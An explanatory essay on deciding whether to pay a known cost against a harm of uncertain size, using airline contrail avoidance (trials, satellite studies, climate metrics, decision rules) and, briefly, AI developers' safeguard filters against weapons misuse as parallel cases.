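# Paying a certain cost to avoid a harm of unknown size: contrail avoidance and AI precaution

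## What makes a certain cost against an uncertain harm a hard choice?

Many useful activities have side effects, which are unintended harms that fall mostly on other people. A mitigation reduces a side effect at some cost. People who can estimate both the harm and the cost can compare them and choose. The comparison is harder when they know the cost in advance but the harm could be anything from trivial to very large.

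One example comes from aviation, where aircraft exhaust can leave a contrail, a trail of ice crystals that lasts for hours in cold, humid air and on average warms the planet. An airline can plan a flight higher or lower to miss that air, but this usually burns slightly more fuel. American Airlines tried this on flights from the United States to Europe between January and May 2025. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports that satellite images showed 62 percent less contrail per kilometre behind the 112 flights that flew the avoidance plan as intended. The researchers could estimate the warming this prevented only from averages, because models of a single contrail's warming are not yet well validated.

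An AI developer can face a similar choice. Its model might help someone build a weapon. Filtering the model's inputs and outputs could reduce that risk, but the filter uses computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards meant to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not yet determined whether the model was capable enough to need them.

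### Risk and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight gave the standard account of what is missing in such cases. He reserved "risk" for situations in which people know, from calculation or past records, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. An insurer with records of 100,000 houses does not know which ones will burn, but it knows roughly how many. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that nobody can form such a group.

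Policy analysts now use the term "deep uncertainty". *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, applies it to cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. Ambiguity, a narrower idea from decision theory, covers cases where the possible outcomes are clear and only their odds are unknown.

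Contrail avoidance involves both risk and uncertainty in Knight's sense. Whether a flight will leave a visible contrail is close to a risk, because the forecast in the American Airlines trial matched the satellite record well across groups of flights. How much a given contrail warms the planet is much closer to an uncertainty. A developer worried that someone will use its model to plan a weapons attack has no comparable set of past cases to count.

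Knight did not think the distinction between a guess and a measured probability always matters. He argued that someone facing a single decision has to turn a vague opinion into something like odds, and then acts on them just as they would on a measured probability. The distinction matters over many decisions, where chance errors tend to cancel. An airline that avoids contrails on thousands of flights gets some of this benefit, because some forecasts will be too high and others too low. But a mistake about how strongly contrails warm the planet in general affects every flight, so it does not average out.

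### The break-even harm

A simple inequality covers the basic decision. Let H be the expected harm if nobody acts: each possible size of the harm multiplied by its probability, all added together. Let e be the fraction of the harm that the mitigation removes, and C its cost in the same units as H. Acting is worthwhile if

e × H > C.

Dividing both sides by e gives H > C/e, where C/e is the break-even harm, the size at which the mitigation's benefit equals its cost.

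Suppose a mitigation costs 10 and removes half of the harm, so the break-even harm is 20. Two experts who estimate the harm at 50 and 5,000 disagree by a factor of a hundred, but both should recommend the mitigation. If their estimates were 1 and 15, neither should. Research into whether the harm is nearer 50 or 5,000 would not change the first decision, though it might justify a more expensive mitigation that also removes the other half.

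The flight-planning software in the American Airlines trial made this kind of comparison. It priced contrail warming at $50 per tonne of CO2-equivalent (the amount of CO2 with the same climate effect over a chosen period) and added that to fuel and other costs. A flight qualified for the trial if its forecast contrail impact was at least 10 tonnes, or $500 at that price. A hypothetical detour that costs $155 and removes 62 percent of the warming would break even if the contrail harm were $250. For a flight with a forecast harm of $500, the forecast could therefore be almost twice too high and the detour would still be worth its cost.

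The same reasoning applies when no money is involved. Gierens (2026), in *Exchange rates, trade-offs and risks in mitigation options for aviation*, imagines an industrial process in which turning a screw cuts methane emissions but raises CO2 emissions. If, for example, each kilogram of methane avoided adds 10 kilograms of CO2, turning the screw helps the climate as long as methane warms at least 10 times as much as CO2, kilogram for kilogram. The best estimate of that ratio over a century is about 28. The estimate is uncertain, but an engineer deciding whether to turn the screw needs only the probability that the true ratio is at least 10.

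American regulators call this break-even analysis. A rule that costs $200 million a year is justified if its benefits are worth at least that much, whatever their exact value. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends the method for rules whose benefits cannot be quantified, and argues that it helps most when the benefits have a known lower or upper bound. He gives the example of a property company that needs a rent of $800 a month to make an investment worthwhile. It does not know what its flats will rent for, but worse flats nearby rent for $900, so it can go ahead.

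The method is less helpful without a bound. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation finalised a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The department expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million but could put a money value on only $265 million to $396 million of benefits. Sunstein puts the shortfall at $200 million or more on most reasonable assumptions. To justify the rule, the remaining benefits, which included sparing parents the experience of killing their own child, had to be worth at least that much, and the department still had to judge whether they were.

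In *Breaking Bad?* (2014), the legal scholar Daniel Farber doubts that bounds are as easy to find as this suggests. He points out that people who cannot give a reliable best estimate may be no better at giving reliable limits, and that agencies have a poor record of imagining the worst case. His examples include the failure to foresee that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown. He also warns against asking only whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point, because a small chance of a harm far above it can decide the matter.

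Suppose the break-even harm is still 20, and the harm is almost certainly 5 but has some chance of being 10,000. If that chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is about 105 and the mitigation is well worthwhile. If it is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is about 15 and the mitigation is not worthwhile. Two experts who hold these different estimates agree that the harm will very probably be trivial, but the decision depends on a probability that they disagree about and that neither may have any good way to measure. The inequality can't settle the decision in this case, so the parties need one of the formal decision rules for choosing without agreed probabilities.

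### Size, sign, efficacy and backfire

So far only the size of the harm has been uncertain. People may also be unsure whether the side effect is harmful at all (its sign), whether the mitigation works (its efficacy), and whether the mitigation causes harm of its own (backfire). In the table, the mitigation costs 1 and normally removes half of the side effect.

| What turns out to be true | Result of acting, compared with doing nothing |
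|---|---|
| The harm is 0 | −1 |
| The harm is 100 | +49 |
| The harm is 100, but the mitigation does nothing | −1 |
| The side effect is really a benefit worth 20 | −11 |
| The harm is 20, and the mitigation adds a new harm of 30 | −21 |

In the first three rows, the worst result is a loss of 1. If the side effect cannot turn out to be a benefit and the mitigation cannot add any harm, acting loses at most the cost of the mitigation, which may be far less than the loss from doing nothing. So uncertainty about the size of the harm cannot by itself make an inexpensive mitigation do much damage. But this holds only for one measure at a time, since someone who spends 1 to prevent each of a thousand imaginary harms loses 1,000.

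Contrails trap heat, but by day they also reflect sunlight, so a daytime contrail may have no net effect or even cool the planet. An airline that avoids a cooling contrail pays for extra fuel and causes warming. Sankar and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing eastbound flights, which mostly cross the Atlantic at night, and by weighting their forecast towards contrails that would spend most of their life in darkness.

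The trial's measured efficacy also depends on which flights are counted. The reduction was 62 percent for flights that followed the avoidance plan, but 11.6 percent across all 1,232 eligible flights, mainly because dispatchers released the plan for only 15.4 percent of them and about half of those flights did not fly it as planned. The break-even harm is about 1.6 times the cost (C/0.62) using the first figure and about 8.6 times the cost (C/0.116) using the second. The first applies to the extra fuel for a single detour, since a flight that ignores the plan burns no extra fuel. The second is a better guide for the costs of running the programme, such as software and staff time, which the airline pays whether or not flights follow the plans. An AI filter's efficacy is also uncertain, because people keep looking for ways around it. Anthropic expected them to find new ones and planned to update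 its defences as they did.

Forecast errors can make contrail avoidance harmful as well as less effective. Smith, Grobler and colleagues (2026), in *The climate opportunities and risks of contrail avoidance*, list three ways for a detour to go wrong. It may be too small to clear the humid air, or unnecessary because the humid air was never there, and in both cases some or all of the extra fuel is wasted. It may also be "perverse" and create a contrail by taking the aircraft into humid air it would otherwise have missed.

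If a mitigation can backfire, causing expected harm B, acting is worthwhile only if e × H − B > C, and the break-even harm rises to (C + B)/e. A detour that creates new contrails causes the same kind of harm it was meant to prevent, so B grows with H. Suppose that detours remove 40 percent of contrail warming but create new contrails whose warming equals 10 percent of the original. The net efficacy is then 30 percent, and the case for detours gets stronger as H rises. If the percentages were reversed, detours would add warming on balance, and a larger H would make them worse. An argument that the harm might be enormous therefore supports a mitigation only if there is separate reason to think that it does more good than harm.

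Smith and colleagues conclude that inaction is the most significant climate risk associated with contrail avoidance. Their simulations let efficacy range from 0 to 100 percent, so avoidance can fail completely but cannot increase contrail warming overall. It can therefore do net harm only through the extra fuel. The conclusion is probably sound for a competent programme with decent forecasts, but it does not show that the forecasts are good enough.

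### The cost is an estimate too

Even the "certain" cost is uncertain. After adjusting for aircraft type, Sankar and colleagues found that flights that followed the avoidance plan used 0.02 percent more fuel than the control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.17 percent less to 1.16 percent more. A realistic fuel penalty could easily fall within that range. In the simulations of *Impact of Forecast Stability on Navigational Contrail Avoidance* (2025), 0.33 percent more fuel was enough to remove 86 percent of the contrails' heating effect. The same simulations removed over a third of it for less than 0.01 percent more fuel, though the authors warn against reading either figure as the true cost of avoidance. The airline also has some control over the cost, which depends on how much of the harm it tries to remove.

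Other parts of the cost are easy to overlook. Extra fuel releases nitrogen oxides and other gases as well as CO2, as Gierens notes, so a comparison with CO2 alone is incomplete. *A scalable system to measure contrail formation on a per-flight basis* (2023) notes that some flights will also burn fuel to avoid contrails they would never have made, because the forecasts were wrong. AI precautions have overlooked costs too. A developer can see the extra computing for its filters, which Anthropic described as moderate, in its own accounts, but those accounts don't include the loss to a chemist whose legitimate question the filter blocks.

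People also react to certainty itself, apart from the amounts at stake. In a well-known example Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No belief about the second urn can justify this, since it cannot hold fewer than 50 red balls and also fewer than 50 black ones. This dislike of unknown odds should make people willing to pay a known cost to be rid of an uncertain harm. But the certainty effect, the tendency to give a sure outcome more weight than a probable one, can make them less willing when the sure outcome is a loss. People will often gamble on a larger, uncertain loss rather than pay to avoid it, and Farber worries that this leads officials to focus on the cost of a measure and give too little weight to the harm it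 would prevent. Because these two tendencies conflict, a strong feeling about whether a detour or a filter is worth the money is weak evidence of whether the harm is above or below the break-even point.

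## How much do contrails warm the climate, and what does it cost to avoid them?

To apply the break-even test, an airline or regulator needs to know how much warming contrails cause and how much extra fuel aircraft burn to avoid them. Researchers mostly estimate that avoiding contrails adds a few tenths of a percent or less to an airline's total fuel use. They are much less sure about the warming. Contrails may alter the Earth's energy balance by half to three times as much as aviation's CO2 does, and that range leaves out some of the uncertainty.

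### How contrails form

Jet engines emit hot exhaust that contains water vapour and tiny particles, mostly soot. The exhaust cools as it mixes with the surrounding air. If that air is cold enough, the vapour condenses on the particles and the droplets freeze into ice crystals. The threshold, known as the Schmidt-Appleman criterion, depends mainly on temperature.

Most contrails vanish within minutes, because their ice crystals turn back into vapour in dry air. Contrails persist only in ice-supersaturated regions, where the relative humidity measured against ice is above 100 percent. Air can stay in this state without forming a cloud, because it often lacks particles on which ice forms easily. An aircraft supplies ice crystals, and vapour from the surrounding air deposits on them. Most of the ice in a long-lived contrail therefore comes from water that was already in the atmosphere.

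Wind then spreads the contrail out. According to *A scalable system to measure contrail formation on a per-flight basis*, a new contrail is about 100 metres wide and takes an average of 41 minutes to show up in satellite images with a resolution of 2 kilometres. After a few hours it may have become contrail cirrus, a broad sheet of ice cloud that looks like natural cirrus. An aircraft typically flies about 150 kilometres through an ice-supersaturated region, but these regions are thin, so a pilot can often avoid one by flying slightly higher or lower.

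Contrails warm the planet by absorbing infrared radiation that would otherwise escape to space. They also cool it by reflecting sunlight, but only during the day, and by an amount that depends on the height of the sun and the surface or clouds below. Over dark ocean, a contrail reflects sunlight that the water would have absorbed, but over ice or bright cloud it adds little reflection. A contrail that forms late in the afternoon may spend most of its life in the dark, when it has no cooling effect.

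Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2025), in *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*, analysed 477,923 flights over the North Atlantic in 2019. They used the Contrail Cirrus Prediction model (CoCiP), which simulates each contrail from formation to disappearance. In their main run, about 38 percent of flights left warming contrails, 14 percent left contrails that cooled the planet on balance, and the rest left no persistent contrail.

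### Why the warming is uncertain

Climate scientists usually compare influences on the climate by their effective radiative forcing. KPMG's *Literature review of aviation's non-CO2 climate impacts and evaluation of existing metrics* (2024), written for the British government, defines this as the energy imbalance that an outside influence causes once the atmosphere has adjusted to it. The most widely cited estimate for contrails, from a 2021 assessment by Lee and colleagues, is 57 milliwatts per square metre, with a 5–95 percent range of 17 to 98. Borella, Steer and colleagues (2026), in *Concept of risk-aware contrail avoidance strategies*, describe the range as half to three times the forcing from aviation's CO2.

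That comparison is easy to misread because the contrail figure comes from one year's flights, while the CO2 figure comes from CO2 that aircraft have emitted since 1940. The range for contrails is wide partly because their net effect is a fairly small difference between two large effects, the heat they trap and the sunlight they reflect. A modest error in either one causes a larger percentage error in the result.

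Contrails seem to cause less surface warming than CO2 for the same forcing. The ratio between the two is called their climate efficacy, and the only three independent estimates Borella and colleagues know of are 0.21, 0.31 and 0.59. The lowest has a statistical range of 0.10 to 0.32. If the true value were 0.10, the benefit of avoiding contrails could be up to 80 percent smaller than Borella and colleagues calculated, but airlines would still burn nearly as much extra fuel to avoid them.

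Johansson and colleagues combined the two uncertainties. They started from a forcing of 62 milliwatts per square metre, CoCiP's estimate for 2019 before the atmosphere adjusts. An efficacy of 0.42 reduced this to 26, with a 5–95 percent range of 8.5 to 88. The top of the range is about ten times the bottom. Applying the same efficacy to the estimate of 57 would double-count some of the adjustments that weaken the effect of contrails, because that figure already includes them.

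It is also uncertain which flights will leave contrails at all, because that prediction depends on humidity forecasts. *A scalable system to measure contrail formation on a per-flight basis* compared forecasts with satellite images of North America from 2019 and 2020. With one common humidity threshold, the forecasts predicted only a third of the contrails in the images, and no contrail appeared for 85 percent of the flight segments where they predicted one. Some of these mismatches came from errors in detecting contrails or matching them to flights. But CoCiP did no better than a simple humidity rule when both used the same weather data, which suggests that the humidity data were the main problem. *The Cost of Contrail Management*, an undated post from the non-profit Contrails.org, counts only 10 commercial aircraft in the world with humidity sensors accurate enough to detect the regions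 where contrails persist.

Forecasts are better at predicting that a humid region exists than at placing it. *Impact of Forecast Stability on Navigational Contrail Avoidance* found that more than 90 percent of the points where aircraft measured ice-supersaturated air were within an hour's flight of such a region in the reconstructed weather record, a loose match given that an hour's flight is about 900 kilometres. Flight planners can allow for such errors. In the paper's simulations, aircraft that had to fly level for at least 90 minutes between altitude changes avoided about 10 percentage points more of the warming than aircraft that could change altitude every 10 minutes, because the longer detours left a margin around each forecast region. Many detours also descended into air too warm for contrails to form, and temperature is easier to forecast than humidity. The simulations tested the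 detours against reconstructed weather, so they don't establish how well the detours would work in the real atmosphere.

The choice of model also matters. Borella and colleagues ran CoCiP with 71 different settings for a night flight from New York to London in March 2024. The predicted climate benefit of rerouting the flight varied by about 30 percent in either direction. When they kept the settings fixed and ran 50 equally likely weather forecasts instead, the benefit ranged from 58 percent lower to 73 percent higher. But changing the settings can't show the effect of processes that CoCiP leaves out or represents badly. APCEMM, a more detailed model, predicts a greater optical depth for contrails over their lifetime, meaning they block more light. Researchers also don't know how far the effects of overlapping contrails add up, which matters most in crowded airspace.

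A contrail also takes up water vapour that might later have formed natural cirrus. If less natural cirrus then forms, some of the contrail's warming replaces warming that would have happened anyway. CoCiP leaves this effect out when it calculates forcing. Effective radiative forcing should include it, so this uncertainty overlaps with the uncertainties about forcing and efficacy.

### Comparing hours with centuries

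Even with perfect measurements, it would be hard to say how many tonnes of CO2 a contrail is worth. The contrail is gone within hours, while about 40 percent of the CO2 from a flight is still in the atmosphere after 100 years and about 20 percent after 1,000. The usual method, global warming potential, adds up the forcing from each over a fixed period. Johansson and colleagues calculated what this implies for a year of global aviation:

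| Period | Contrail effect as a multiple of the effect of the year's CO2 |
|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.57 |
| 100 years | 0.33 |
| 500 years | 0.094 |

The contrails do the same thing in every row. Only the CO2 total grows, because a longer period counts more of its effect.

Economists more often use a discount rate, which gives later damage less weight. Johansson and colleagues found that, at a rate of about 2 percent a year, contrails cause 0.075 to 0.097 times as much damage as aviation's CO2, depending on how much the world warms. At about 4.3 percent, the ratio was 0.46 to 0.57. Including uncertainty about forcing and efficacy widened the full range to about 0.02 to 2.

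The discount rate in their model follows a standard formula:

r = ηg + δ

Here g is the growth of consumption per person, η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, and δ is the extra weight given to the present simply because it comes first. Economists can try to forecast g, but δ is an ethical choice, and some philosophers and economists argue that it should be close to zero.

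Better measurements and models could narrow the gaps in knowledge about forcing, efficacy, humidity, model structure and the response of natural cirrus. The choice of time horizon or discount rate is mostly a value judgement. Johansson and colleagues say that the level of certainty a policymaker should require before calling a measure effective is mostly a value judgement too. That level also determines the rules for rerouting individual flights. Mixing gaps in knowledge with value judgements causes confusion, because experts who agree on every physical fact could still disagree several-fold about the value of an avoided contrail.

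### Measuring the warming from space

Until recently, nearly all estimates of total contrail warming came from models. Researchers could find young, straight contrails in satellite images, but lost track of them once the contrails spread and merged with natural clouds. A September 2026 study from Google avoids this problem by not looking for contrails.

In *Observational constraints on net radiative forcing confirm aviation contrail warming*, Sonabend-W, Geraedts and colleagues (2026) used wind data and recorded flight paths over the Americas from April 2019 to April 2020 to calculate where the air behind each aircraft drifted over the next 12 hours. They then calculated the traffic density in each satellite pixel, in kilometres of drifted flight path per square kilometre, and tested whether pixels with more drifted traffic sent less heat to space and reflected more sunlight.

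A simple comparison of busy and quiet pixels would be misleading, because traffic varies with the season, the hour and the place, and so do clouds and sunlight. The researchers therefore needed an estimate of what each pixel would have looked like without aircraft. They took it from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that doesn't represent contrails. In simplified form, their equation for heat is

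observed heat to space = a + b × (heat expected from ERA5) + c + d × (traffic density)

where c is an adjustment for the type of cloud in the pixel and d is the change in escaping heat for each unit of extra traffic. The value of d can also differ between cloud types. For reflected sunlight they used a more complicated equation that also adjusts for the angle of the sun, the temperature and the brightness of the surface.

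They compared the results with CoCiP's estimates for the same flights, region and 12-hour limit. All the figures are in gigajoules per kilometre flown, and positive numbers mean warming.

| Effect | Satellite estimate (95% interval) | CoCiP |
|---|---|---|
| Trapped heat | 51.1 (43.2 to 59.1) | 57.8 |
| Reflected sunlight | −17.3 (−30.2 to −4.1) | −30.2 |
| Net warming | 33.7 (20.8 to 47.8) | 27.5 |

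The whole interval for net warming is above zero, which is good evidence that contrails over the Americas warm the planet on average. CoCiP's net figure also lies within the interval. The two methods differ mainly in their estimates of reflected sunlight. The satellite estimate is 43 percent lower than CoCiP's for reflected sunlight but only 12 percent lower for trapped heat, so its estimate of net warming is 23 percent higher.

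These are averages over every kilometre flown, including the many that produced no contrail. The American Airlines trial equated 3,360 gigajoules of contrail energy with one tonne of CO2-equivalent, measured over 100 years. At 33.7 gigajoules per kilometre, an average 5,000-kilometre flight would cause contrail warming equivalent to about 50 tonnes of CO2.

Sonabend-W and colleagues checked their method on data where they knew the answer. In one test, they moved the traffic map forward by four days, so that it no longer matched the real contrails, and added the effect of simulated contrails to the satellite data. The method recovered the simulated effect to within its margin of error. When they shuffled the traffic at random, the estimated effect was close to zero. These tests make a simple statistical mistake unlikely, but they can't rule out some unmeasured feature of the weather that affects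 both where aircraft fly and how much heat escapes, a risk in any observational study.

The study also covers only one region, and Europe and Asia have different weather. It leaves out any effects of contrails after 12 hours. It captures some of the response of natural cirrus because it uses measurements of the real atmosphere. But it measures energy rather than surface temperature, so it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about climate efficacy. Airlines also can't use an average over a year of traffic to predict whether a particular flight will leave a harmful contrail.

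### A few flights do most of the harm

About 20 percent of flights leave persistent contrails, but Borella and colleagues note that only about 2 to 5 percent of flights cause 80 percent of the forcing. Over the North Atlantic, the forcing is spread across more flights, and Johansson and colleagues put the share responsible for 80 percent of it at about 10 percent. Airlines can therefore limit the cost of avoidance by leaving most flights unchanged.

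The New York to London flight that Borella and colleagues modelled is one of the harmful ones. On its cheapest route it would have burned 47.7 tonnes of fuel and caused 288 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, including 128 from contrails. Flying below the humid region would have reduced the contrail part to 2 tonnes. It would also have burned half a tonne more fuel, an increase of 1 percent, which would have added about 1.6 tonnes of CO2. The detour would still help the climate even if the estimate of contrail warming were far too high, provided that the forecast had put the humid region in roughly the right place.

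Contrails.org says on its website, *We can drastically cut aviation's climate impact*, that adjusting 5 percent of flights could avoid up to 80 percent of contrail warming at "near-zero cost". To reach 80 percent, planners would have to know in advance which flights to adjust, and every detour would have to work.

Estimates of the fuel penalty depend on whether they count only the rerouted flights or the whole fleet. *The Cost of Contrail Management* describes a simulation of about 85,000 American Airlines flight plans and an earlier trial by the airline and Google. In the trial, pilots delayed climbing or began descending early to avoid humid air. The table compares these results with two other sets.

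| Source | Reduction | Extra fuel on rerouted flights | Extra fuel across all flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation in *The Cost of Contrail Management* | 73% of warming | often 1–3% | 0.11% |
| Simulation by Borella and colleagues, 1,747 transatlantic flights | 95% of warming | 0.35% | 0.14% |
| Earlier American Airlines and Google trial | 54% of contrail length | 2% | about 0.1%, if 5% of flights reroute |
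| Sankar and colleagues, flights flown as planned | 62% of contrail length | 0.02% (−1.17% to 1.16%) | not measured |

The largest reduction in warming comes from a simulation that used the same forecast and model both to choose the routes and to score them. Trials with real flights achieved smaller reductions, but the results aren't directly comparable because the trials measured contrail length rather than warming.

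*The Cost of Contrail Management* also estimates the cost of avoidance, assuming that the world's airlines would burn 0.3 percent more fuel. The extra fuel and related costs would come to $732 million a year, or $19 per flight. Forecasting, research and staff would add relatively little. If avoidance removes 70 percent of contrail warming, it costs about $1.75 per tonne of CO2-equivalent, with a range from $0.50 to $14. For comparison, the post puts the European carbon price at around $60 per tonne and the cheapest sustainable aviation fuel at around $130.

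The central figure is probably too low because it is based on a year of contrails being equivalent to 652 million tonnes of CO2 over 100 years. Applying Johansson and colleagues' ratio of 0.33 to the 885 million tonnes of CO2 that aviation emitted in 2019 gives about 290 million tonnes, which would raise the cost to about $4 per tonne. *A scalable system to measure contrail formation on a per-flight basis* estimated that forecast errors, which lead to missed contrails and unnecessary detours, multiply the cost per tonne by roughly ten. Both corrections together could raise it to about $40. That combination is pessimistic, because the 70 percent already allows for some forecast errors and forecasts have since improved. Even $40 is below the carbon price, though it is not near zero.

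If burning 0.3 percent more fuel removes 70 percent of contrail warming, avoidance helps the climate as long as contrails do more than about 0.4 percent as much harm as aviation's CO2 (0.003 divided by 0.7). The lowest ratio of contrail harm to CO2 harm that Johansson and colleagues consider is 2 percent, more than four times that break-even point. At that ratio, avoidance would do net harm to the climate only if the same extra fuel removed less than 15 percent of the warming. The choice of time horizon therefore changes the size of the benefit, but it is unlikely to change whether a reasonably effective programme helps the climate. This holds for a whole fleet, though not for every detour.

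### The American Airlines trial

The American Airlines trial tested whether dispatchers would choose the new routes, whether crews would fly them, and whether fewer contrails would form as a result, all within the airline's normal planning system. Simulations can't answer these questions. The trial covered 28 pairs of cities, and every two or three weeks Sankar and colleagues randomly assigned each pair to treatment or control with equal probability. The threshold of 10 tonnes of forecast contrail impact applied to both groups, and left 1,232 eligible flights in the treatment group and 1,172 in the control group.

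For treatment flights, the dispatcher saw a coloured border on the screen and a contrail-avoiding plan beside the usual ones, and could choose whether to use it. For control flights, neither dispatchers nor pilots saw anything unusual. After the trial ended, a computer system searched satellite images for contrails and matched them to flights, using wind data to work out where each trail would have drifted. The researchers had already fixed the groups they would compare.

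In the control group, visible contrails formed along 5.9 percent of the distance flown. The 11.6 percent reduction across all eligible treatment flights has a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.1 to 20.3 percent. For the 62 percent reduction in the 112 flights flown as planned, the interval is 47.1 to 75.3 percent.

The first result is an "intention-to-treat" estimate of what the programme achieved as the airline ran it. It keeps the benefit of randomisation because it compares whole groups, counting every flight assigned to the treatment whether or not it avoided anything. The second result estimates the effect of actually flying the detour. It no longer compares random groups, because dispatchers and circumstances decided which flights were among the 112. For example, dispatchers said they chose fewer avoidance plans when they were busy, and storms can make them busy. If stormy days also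 bring more contrails, the 112 flights would have had fewer contrails than average even without a detour.

Sankar and colleagues checked for this by comparing the routes crews flew with the ordinary plans the software had produced for the same flights. By this measure, the detours cut expected contrail length by 49.2 percent (interval 34.9 to 60.9 percent). Half is therefore a more cautious estimate than 62 percent of how much a completed detour reduces contrails.

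The 11.6 percent reduction probably overstates the effect of the avoidance plans. Dispatchers released these plans for 15.4 percent of eligible flights, and contrail formation on those flights was about 30 percent lower than in the control group. That accounts for a reduction of about 5 percent across the whole treatment group. The rest must come from treatment flights that used ordinary plans, so it probably reflects chance or differences between the routes. A true effect of 5 percent would be well within the confidence interval. The interval may also be too narrow, because the researchers calculated it as if they had assigned each flight separately. They actually assigned whole routes for weeks at a time, and flights on the same route often share the same weather.

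The fuel data show the same problem. After adjusting for aircraft type, Sankar and colleagues found that the treatment group as a whole used 0.55 percent less fuel than the control group, a barely statistically significant difference. Avoiding contrails is very unlikely to save fuel, and they attribute the result to remaining differences in routes, weather or load. Among the 112 flights flown as planned, they detected no difference, but the margin of error was wide enough to hide the 0.1 to 0.2 percent increase in fuel use that simulations suggest across an airline's flights.

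A drop in visible contrails may not reduce warming by the same proportion. The satellite can't detect every contrail, and detours may do less to prevent the ones it misses. One comparison with sharper images found that a single frame from this type of satellite shows only 42 percent of contrail length. But the missing contrails may not matter much, since another study estimated that under clear skies, contrails that become visible at some point account for 97 percent of the heat trapped.

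A bigger limitation is that the trial's warming figures rest on averages. Sankar and colleagues multiplied the observed contrail length by average values from CoCiP for the season, latitude and time of day. This gave warming reductions of 13.7 percent for all eligible flights and 69.3 percent for those flown as planned. The method can show that the airline avoided contrails at times and places where they usually warm the planet, but not whether these particular contrails would have been unusually harmful or nearly harmless.

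Several practical problems seem to have limited take-up. Dispatchers disliked plans that made aircraft climb or descend mid-flight. The software made it harder than usual to combine avoidance with the standard tracks across the Atlantic, and its map showed the humid regions only from above, so dispatchers couldn't easily see why a plan changed altitude. Pilots didn't have the contrail information on their own devices. An airline could fix some of these problems cheaply, which might bring the result for the whole programme closer to the result for completed detours.

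### The Maastricht trial and the researchers' interests

An earlier randomised trial relied on air traffic controllers instead of dispatchers. Sausen and colleagues reported in 2023 that controllers at Maastricht, who manage the upper airspace over part of north-west Europe, changed aircraft altitudes to avoid humid air. According to Sankar and colleagues, this also reduced the number of observed contrails, but it depended on special communication channels and manual work that would be hard to extend to normal traffic. Controllers can act on fresher information than dispatchers, who plan hours before departure, but controllers have little time to spare, and training new ones is slow. The Maastricht trial tried to prevent all persistent contrails, including those that cause little warming, whereas the American forecast gave more weight to those likely to form at night. Neither trial measured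 warming directly. More trials are coming, including two in Operation Blue Skies, a British programme announced in the University of Cambridge's *Operation Blue Skies takes off* (2026).

Many of the people who produced this evidence have a stake in contrail avoidance. The researchers who wrote up the American trial work for Google, American Airlines, Contrails.org, Imperial College London and Flightkeys, which supplies the airline's planning software. Breakthrough Energy, a group of organisations that promotes the transition to net-zero emissions, runs Contrails.org, and the International Council on Clean Transportation gave the airline a grant to help start the trial. The satellite study's six authors all work for Google, and three of them also worked on the trial. *Concept of risk-aware contrail avoidance strategies* has four authors, two of whom founded a consultancy that aims to reduce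 aviation's climate impact.

These interests don't all favour the same answer, since an airline also has reasons to avoid new costs and delays. The researchers also took precautions, such as analysing the satellite images only after the trial had ended. A more serious weakness is that much of the evidence depends on the same model, CoCiP. It supplied the warming estimates for the American trial, most of the simulations and the North Atlantic analysis by Johansson and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The satellite study matters mainly because its warming estimate doesn't come from CoCiP, though its authors are not independent of the rest of the field.

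## Which decision rules apply when the size of a harm is unknown?

For a whole fleet, even low estimates of contrail warming are above the break-even harm, so airlines can act without knowing exactly how large the warming is. The choice is harder when estimates fall on both sides of the break-even harm and nobody can say which are more likely to be right. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. Some require a probability for every possible harm, some require no probabilities, and others allow for experts who disagree about the probabilities.

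In an invented example, a company's activity has a side effect that will do harm of 1, 10 or 100. The company can pay 5 to prevent all of it. It cares about harm to other people as much as its own costs, so it adds the two together. The table shows the total loss in each case.

| | Harm is 1 | Harm is 10 | Harm is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Decision theorists call the columns "states of the world". They usually measure results in utility, a scale of how good each result is for the person deciding. On that scale, losing 100 could be more than ten times as bad as losing 10. For simplicity, we treat the numbers in the table as utilities, so a loss of 5 is a utility of −5.

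### Using one set of probabilities

The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility:

expected utility = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first state, u₁ is the option's utility in that state, and so on. If the harm is almost certainly 1 but might be 100, the company should act when the chance of 100 is above about 4 percent, because the expected loss from doing nothing then exceeds 5, the cost of the mitigation.

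The main argument for this rule is a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. He showed that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if they had assigned a probability to every state and were maximising expected utility. One condition is the sure-thing principle, which is that a result two options share in some state should not affect the choice between them. Many people knowingly break these conditions when they prefer Ellsberg's urn with known odds.

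Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, object that the theorem gives people a reason to have probabilities but doesn't specify which ones. A company that puts the chance of the large harm at 2 percent will do nothing, and one that puts it at 6 percent will act. If neither has evidence for its figure, Gilboa and Marinacci doubt that it is rational to base an important decision on it. They think it is more rational for a company to admit that it doesn't know the probability.

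The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, by contrast, argues that people can always assign probabilities, because every rule for deciding without them is terrible. The rules below do have serious defects. But even if they are all worse than using a best guess, that doesn't make an arbitrary guess reliable.

Someone with no idea which state is more likely could use the Laplace rule, or equal weighting, which gives every state the same probability. The average loss from doing nothing is then (1 + 10 + 100) / 3 = 37, far more than the 5 it costs to act, so the company should act.

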